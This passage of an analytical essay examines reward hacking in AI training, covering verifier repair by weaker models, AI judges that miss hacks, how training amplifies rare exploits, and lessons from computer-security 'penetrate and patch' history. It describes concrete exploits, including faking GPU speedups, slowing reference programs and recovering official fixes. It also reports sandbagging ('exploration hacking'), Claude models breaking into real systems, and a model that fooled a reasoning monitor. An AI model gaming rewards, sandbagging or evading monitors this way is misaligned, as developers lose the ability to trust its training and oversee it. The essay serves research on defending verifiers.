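Isolation blocked most of the published exploits, which depend on tampering with shared programs. It made little difference to attackers that could read the verifier's code. The loop helped against those attackers, but all three could still cheat on most of the tasks.

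After the repairs, the published exploits were the easiest test to pass, and a developer who used only those would have seen a success rate of 6.9 percent for Opus 5. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that fixed test sets and low-budget automated attacks had likewise overstated how robust language models' safeguards were.

The loop had little effect on how often the verifiers accepted honest solutions on Terminal Bench. They accepted 91.2 percent of Opus 5's honest attempts after the loop, compared with 93.1 percent before. Gemini's figure fell from 80.7 to 79.1 percent, and Sol's rose from 90.5 to 92.5 percent. When the researchers switched off the checks on each repair, only 71.2 percent of Opus 5's honest attempts passed.

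Giving the weaker attacker the verifier's code also made the finished tasks much harder to cheat on. With no help, Opus 5 could cheat on 17.6 percent of them, compared with 45.1 percent when the weaker attacker didn't have the code. In the earlier paper, Zhong and colleagues found that repairs by a model without the code could make cheating easier. On Terminal Bench, those repairs raised the share of successful attempts from 43 to 51 percent when the attacker had descriptions of known exploits, perhaps because the repairs added new mechanisms to exploit.

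Later rounds brought smaller gains. The share of tasks that Opus 5 could cheat on when given the code fell from 99.0 to 84.3 percent in the first two rounds, but only from 74.5 to 71.6 percent in the last five. Fuzzing follows a similar pattern, with each further bug taking more effort to find. The loop cost only about $1.45 per task, so most developers could afford to run it for longer or with a better model.

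The results on the other two benchmarks were less even. KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics chips, and the researchers used a somewhat different model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to repair 53 of its verifiers. Opus 5 could no longer cheat any of them without help, but it could still cheat 88.7 percent after reading the code. The figures for Sol and Gemini with the code were 90.6 and 75.5 percent. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, of which the researchers used 155:

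| Attacker on SETA | No help, before → after | Verifier's code, before → after | Honest attempts accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.4 → 50.3 | 100 → 86.5 | 95.3 → 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.0 → 31.0 | 96.1 → 82.6 | 94.2 → 90.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0 → 41.9 | 99.4 → 86.5 | 92.5 → 84.5 |

The repairs therefore blocked fewer attacks on SETA and rejected more honest work.

A model in training normally sees only the task, so the condition with no help is the closest to ordinary use. But three attempts would almost certainly miss an exploit that a model finds once in 1,000 tries, and training may involve thousands of tries. The higher figures with the verifier's code show that many exploits remain for a model to find during training.

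### The AI judge

An attack counted as successful only if it earned the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol judged it a hack. Sol was also one of the three attackers, so it judged its own attempts. In the earlier audit, the researchers hand-checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no honest solutions mislabeled as hacks. That is reassuring about false alarms, but the check doesn't test whether a judge misses hacks.

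As repairs remove the crude exploits, the remaining ones may look more like real solutions, such as a program that completes most of the task and fakes the rest. If Sol missed more of these exploits, the fall in successful attacks would look larger than it was.

Rajan shows that an AI judge can do badly at a related job, deciding whether a new test would block a known exploit. The judge answered yes in 61 cases that could be settled by running the tests, and it was right in only 31 of them. In one run it reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Deciding whether an attempt was a hack may well be easier, and Sol could often see what the attacker had done. Still, Zeng and colleagues' percentages would be more convincing if a program or a person had checked a sample from each stage.

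### Repair and prediction

Stronger models cheated much less often after a weaker model had worked on the verifiers, and honest solutions mostly still passed. The experiment is good evidence that a weaker model can help repair verifiers, but much weaker evidence that its failures show where stronger models will also fail.

The weaker model's successes predicted the stronger models' successes. The researchers had chosen the 102 Terminal Bench tasks partly because Luna could cheat on them, and Opus 5 could cheat on the original versions of all 102 when it had the verifier's code. Opus 4.6's successes in Firefox had likewise predicted Mythos Preview's.

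Judging the failures requires knowing which tasks Luna had stopped breaking and how the stronger models did on those. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many tasks the loop declared robust, or the stronger models' success rate on them. With the code, Opus 5 failed to break 29 of the 102 repaired tasks, so if Luna had stopped breaking more than 29, Opus 5 must have broken some of those.

The paper follows two such tasks in detail, with different results. In one, from SETA, a model had to fix a program that starts and stops other programs. Luna's attacks failed after four repairs, and Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts with the code. In the other, from KernelBench, a model had to write a faster way to compute an average on a graphics chip. Terra's attacks failed after five repairs, but Opus 5 found another exploit. It moved the calculation to the computer's main processor and gave the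 graphics chip only trivial work. The verifier timed only the graphics chip, so it reported a huge improvement.

Even as a claim about the weaker model, "robust" is modest. If three independent attempts fail, the chance of success on the next one could still be as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The attacker can read about its earlier failures, so its attempts aren't fully independent, but three is still a small sample.

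Zhong and colleagues come closer to a real test of prediction, though for only one verifier, which 100 KernelBench tasks share. Their weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash. They let it attack and repair under different conditions until it found no more exploits, then scored 49 attacks from each of two stronger models, neither of which had seen the verifier's code:

| What the weaker model had | Round in which it stopped | Successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 | Successful attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
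|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs made | | 61% | 76% |
| Neither the code nor repairs from other tasks | 2 | 61% | 20% |
| Repairs from other tasks | 5 | 6% | 0% |
| The verifier's code | 8 | 0% | 0% |

When the weaker model had no extra help, it gave up after two rounds, and Opus 4.7 succeeded exactly as often as it had against the original verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from the same family as the weaker model, did much worse than before. This may be because related models look for similar exploits, but two attackers are too few to be sure. When the weaker model could read the code, its failure predicted the stronger models' results much better, since neither of them succeeded at all.

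The researchers collected the stronger models' attacks once and scored the same attacks against every version of the verifier. The attackers got no feedback and couldn't adapt to the repairs, so the zeros may understate how often a model that trains against the verifier would exploit it.

A weak but well-informed tester can also find exploits that stronger attackers miss. With both the code and repairs from other tasks, Gemini 3 Flash was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although the stronger models' attacks had all failed from the eighth round on. One of its exploits targeted the verifier's speedup calculation, which divides the reference program's time by the submission's. Flash slowed the reference program down, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without the code, did not find that exploit in 49 attempts.

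## Which security lessons hold for AI objectives

Computer security researchers have long attacked systems, repaired them and attacked them again, and Zeng and colleagues did much the same with verifiers. How much of security's experience applies to AI objectives depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### Recognising a successful attack

A memory error is easy to recognise. Carlini and colleagues call AddressSanitizer a perfect crash oracle and had no false positives from it in FFmpeg. FFmpeg's programmers never want the program to write outside its own memory, so nobody has to work out what they intended.

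With an AI objective, someone has to decide whether the model did what the developers meant. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Mythos Preview. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model kept gaming it by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Any one of those caveats might have been honest and useful, so the exploit would have been hard to spot in a single answer.

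A search can find an exploit without anyone noticing. Suppose a verifier has ten exploits, all equally easy to find, and the judge reviewing the attempts recognises only eight of them. The searchers find all ten, but the judge records two as honest solutions. Once the developers have fixed the other eight, every later search will report no exploits, however long it runs. A model that trains with this verifier can still earn the reward through the two that remain. Estimates of residual risk won't reveal them either.

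People, like programs, sometimes dismiss correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had done this with warnings about training environments (tasks together with their files, tools and verifiers), so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Software security has the same problem outside memory errors, as when the scanner logged in as `admin` but did not report it. AI objectives are more like such cases than like memory errors, and fuzzers are much less useful there.

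Researchers can get something close to a crash oracle by planting flaws themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known flaws to command-line tasks, so that a program can detect with certainty when a model exploits one. This measures how readily a model cheats, but it can't find flaws that nobody planted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which takes the same approach, acknowledges that a model may open a forbidden file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a planted bug by accident. Deciding whether a model cheated can therefore require considering its motives, which is unnecessary when detecting memory errors.

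### What drives the attacker

An intruder usually wants something in particular, such as a customer database, and ignores flaws that don't lead to it. This is one reason attackers use so few of the vulnerabilities that testers record. Training, however, reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Developers therefore can't assume that most exploits in a verifier will go unused, as most software vulnerabilities do.

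Training can also make a rare exploit common. Suppose a model uses an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts at a hard task. The exploit always earns the reward, while honest attempts earn it 20 percent of the time. A tester who runs the model 100 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing the exploit.

Now suppose the developers train the model in rounds of 10,000 attempts. About ten attempts in the first round will use the exploit. Real training adjusts the model in small steps, but a crude version would simply copy each attempt in proportion to the reward it earned. The exploit pays five times as much as an honest attempt on average, so its odds grow fivefold each round:

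```
odds of the exploit after k rounds = (1 / 999) × 5^k
```

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 76% |

Even a tester who had measured the original rate perfectly would have been badly wrong about the trained model.

If the exploit started at one in a million, it would need only four or five more rounds to become equally common, but it would first have to appear in an attempt. At 10,000 attempts per round, that takes 100 rounds on average, and a run of 20 rounds would have an 82 percent chance of never producing it. The exploit also spreads more slowly when honest attempts often succeed. If they succeeded 90 percent of the time, an exploit that started at one in 1,000 would need 66 rounds to reach half of all attempts.

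Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports similar growth in a real but very small language model. The company asked the model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81 percent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100.

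Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe goes further than the experiment supports. Each training step used 128 stories, so even "Tuesday" would have come up about once every five steps without any reinforcement. The experiment didn't test an exploit so rare that the model never produces it during training. A model is also much more likely to write a certain word by chance than to build an object that counts as equal to everything.

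In another of the company's experiments, the exploit also spread more slowly when the model could earn credit honestly. The model wrote short texts that had to meet seven requirements, and the secret word was "silver". When the model earned credit for each requirement and could steadily improve, "silver" took 77 steps to appear in half of the texts. When it earned credit only for meeting all the requirements at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" took 38 steps. Developers may therefore be able to slow down an exploit they haven't found by choosing tasks that the model can learn to do honestly, an option that penetration testers can't offer a bank.

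### What the tester can use

An AI developer can test a verifier against nearly the same attacker it will face in training, whereas a bank can't hire its future intruders to test its security. Before training starts, the developer can run the model it plans to train on the verifier thousands of times and even show it the verifier's code, which few penetration testers get to see. In the earlier notation, the tester's distribution P can match the attacker's distribution Q almost exactly, at least for the first round of training.

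The match gets worse as training changes the model. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They built 32 simulated settings from real regulations, leaving out later amendments that had closed loopholes. With the same total number of attempts, Qwen3-30B's plans covered 54 percent of those loopholes without further training and 61 percent when the researchers trained it on the simulated outcomes.

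A search before training found almost as many loopholes as training did, although the two figures don't show how many loopholes both found. The result may also overstate the untrained model's ability to find loopholes. The researchers took the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may have read about some of them, whereas it is very unlikely to have read about an exploit in a new verifier.

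Even a test of the right model can miss misbehaviour if it leaves out the situation in which the misbehaviour occurs. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs.

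Developers also can't use models that don't exist yet, so they have to use today's strongest models as stand-ins. Those models might hold back. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids its best answer so that training won't change its behaviour. The agenda leaves open whether models do this in practice. If they do, a search could miss exploits that the model already knows. Hired testers can also keep quiet about a flaw, but a client can hire a second, independent team.

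### What a repair changes

A programmer fixes the thermostat parser by adding a check that the requested length is no more than eight characters. The parser still does the job it was written for.

Repairing the median verifier is harder. To block the object that counts as equal to everything, the developers might require the answer to be one of Python's built-in number types. But a correct solution might use NumPy, a popular numerical library that returns its own type of number. The repaired verifier would reject that solution, so the task would have an extra condition that nobody intended, even though its instructions hadn't changed.

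Rajan counts a new test as a repair only if the correct patch passes it and the exploit fails it. That is a sensible minimum, but the bad repair above would meet it if the official solution used ordinary Python numbers. Zeng and colleagues checked more widely, yet one proposed repair accepted all 11 saved honest solutions and failed to copy a file that a different honest solution needed. They caught the mistake only because a model made a new attempt at the task. Like a tester, who sees only a sample of the possible exploits, a repairer sees only a sample of the possible honest solutions.

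A repair aimed at a known exploit can make a model use the exploit more. Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which ruled out the secret word, "silver". But many ordinary words contain a "v", so the stated task also became much harder. Once the model stopped improving at that task, using "silver" was the easiest way left to earn more reward, and the model used it more.

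Other repairs have barely affected how often models complete their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that stricter environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent across all its models and tasks, while the success rate went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The two most effective measures were protecting the evaluation and restricting which files a model could open. These mainly limit what a model can tamper with and don't change what counts as a correct answer, which may be why the success rate fell so little.

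Fixing a verifier also doesn't fix a model that has already trained with it. When Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview in February 2026, it discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing. The damage can spread beyond the original tasks. After Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 real environments with known exploits, that model tended to break out of its sandbox in simulations and was willing to tamper with its own reward.

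### The criticism of "penetrate and patch"

In the 1970s, security experts were already arguing about the limits of testing and repair. The US Air Force wanted a single computer to hold secret and top secret files for users with different clearances. One candidate was Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell that had unusually good security for its time.

Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, repeatedly broke into the Multics operating system. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they concluded that a "tiger team" of expert testers can show that vulnerabilities exist but can't prove that there are none. They also argued that patches and add-ons couldn't fix the weaknesses in operating systems of the time, and that developers would have to rebuild them with security as a basic requirement.

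Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described how a Multics user could change a request after the system had checked that it was allowed but before the system carried it out. He wrote that Honeywell then produced a new version that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

The testers also added a backdoor to Honeywell's master copy of Multics, using fewer than ten of its roughly 100,000 instructions. It would have kept working after Honeywell fixed the flaw that had let the testers in. Honeywell couldn't find it, even after learning that it existed and how it worked. A model that keeps cheating after its developers have fixed the verifier presents a similar problem, although nobody planted the behaviour on purpose.

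Schell called this cycle a "penetrate and patch treadmill". New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker would probably also be someone new. Schell considered it fortunate, in a way, that the computers of the day were easy to break into, because the greater danger would come when a tiger team failed and people took its failure as proof of security.

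Schell's alternative was a security kernel, a core that controls all access to data. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for its designers to prove it correct. Mistakes elsewhere in the system then can't expose protected data. Schell was writing shortly after the Air Force had cancelled its work on security kernels, and he wanted that work revived, so he had a strong motive to make testing look futile. The break-ins are still good evidence that repeated patching had failed on those systems.

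Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) disputes Schell's claim, made in a later talk, that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. The post argues that such software is merely too hard to patch. This is a fair objection to relying on a proof alone, since the designers may have left something out of what they set out to prove, but it doesn't make a failed break-in better evidence of security.

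Karger and Schell took a more moderate view of testing in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). By then one of them worked in a laboratory that carried out authorised break-ins, and they agreed that such tests find flaws worth fixing. But they wrote that a test that finds nothing shows only that the particular team failed to find anything.

### Safeguards that don't rely on finding every flaw

The nearest AI counterpart to a security kernel is a verifier that is small and exact enough to prove correct. Such a verifier is feasible when a program can fully define success, as with a formal mathematical proof or the policy rules in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Most objectives, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a well-designed program, have no formal definition against which to prove a verifier correct.

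Isolation carries over much better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that a model couldn't bring a sabotaged set-up into the verifier. They also removed later changes from the copies of each project. Developers often build such tasks by copying a project's whole history and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the official fix in the copy. *Coding or Cheating?* examines models that try to recover it. Isolation can stop a model from altering the verifier or looking up the answer, but not from submitting an invalid solution that the verifier accepts, such as the lookup table for medians.

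Memory-safe languages prevent a class of mistakes. The original developers of Multics chose PL/I, in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the program automatically cuts off anything longer. In PL/I, the thermostat parser would have dropped the ninth character. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics' security problems. But the protection is incomplete. Carlini and colleagues report a memory error in a virtual machine program written in a memory-safe language, in one of the places where the code had to handle memory directly.

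Developers can rule out some mistakes in AI objectives by building every environment to the same rules. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rewrote the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors. Environments and rewards now have to follow an agreed specification. Such a specification can require every verifier to run in isolation. But no programming language or template can guarantee that a reward matches what its developers meant, so developers can't rule out the most important class of mistakes the way a memory-safe language rules out many memory errors.

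Layered defences are meant to work even when one of them fails. Anthropic says it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, in the evaluations that led to the break-ins. It now also wants explicit limits in the instructions, a check that the sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can stop a run. The developers in the Beam report also added checks beyond isolation. A second model examined submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classified as hacks received no reward. Other AI judges looked for tasks that no attempt had solved, in case the verifier was broken or too strict.

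If three layers of defense each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But layers can fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident with Mythos 5. The model had insisted that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this too. Karger and Schell considered "defense in depth" a marketing label for several ineffective measures. A judge that decides which submissions earn a reward is also part of the objective, so a model in training can benefit from fooling it.

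Good security testers report what they searched and how hard they tried. In its investigation of the break-ins, for example, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. A fourth later turned up in transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Readers who know the size of both searches can see how much stronger the evidence from the second one is.

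Developers could easily do the same for verifiers. The report would state which model attacked, what it could see, how many attempts it made, who judged them, and how many honest solutions still passed. Leaving out which model attacked would be misleading, since Rajan's stronger model broke more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one.

### Two readings of the same history

Carlini and colleagues see fuzzing as an encouraging precedent. When people first ran fuzzers at scale, some worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now an important part of how defenders protect open-source software. They expect language models to follow the same path eventually, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before releasing new code, but they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells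 such models, but OSS-Fuzz has helped fix thousands of vulnerabilities, which supports their account of fuzzing's history.

Zeng and colleagues have a similar hope for AI objectives, and propose that developers use current models to prepare verifiers for future ones. After their repairs, Opus 5 working without help failed to cheat on 201 of the 295 tasks it could cheat on before. AI developers also decide when a stronger attacker arrives, whereas a software company can't delay a rival's new hacking tool. They can therefore have a new model search the verifiers for exploits before training it with them, and again at intervals during training.

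On the other reading, which follows Karger and Schell, a test that finds no flaws mainly reflects the tester's skill. UK AISI has a related worry about AI training. Developers correct cheating by fixing exploitable environments as they find them, which probably leaves the exploits that are harder to catch. In its agenda, UK AISI asks researchers to model this process and doesn't treat the outcome as settled.

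Liu and colleagues found some evidence for the pessimistic view. Whenever their model found a loophole, they added a written rule against it and continued training. The model never stopped finding loopholes, and they became subtler and harder to detect. This is partly guaranteed by the set-up, which ranks the model's plans against one another and gives the most reward to the highest-scoring plan that breaks no rule, so there is always pressure to find another loophole. A coding task with a good verifier also rewards honest solutions, and a model that can already solve the task has less to gain from cheating.

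The two readings are partly about different things, since fuzzing can remove thousands of vulnerabilities without showing how many are left. They conflict on whether repairs can outpace the new flaws developers create. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 environments a month, 10 percent of them are exploitable, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of those. Then 20 exploitable environments enter training every month. A better searcher that catches 95 percent would cut this to five, but the total would keep growing. If the developer instead kept the same 1,000 environments for years and had each new model search them for exploits, the number of exploitable ones could keep falling, as long as repairs didn't introduce new exploits and the judge could still recognise the old ones.
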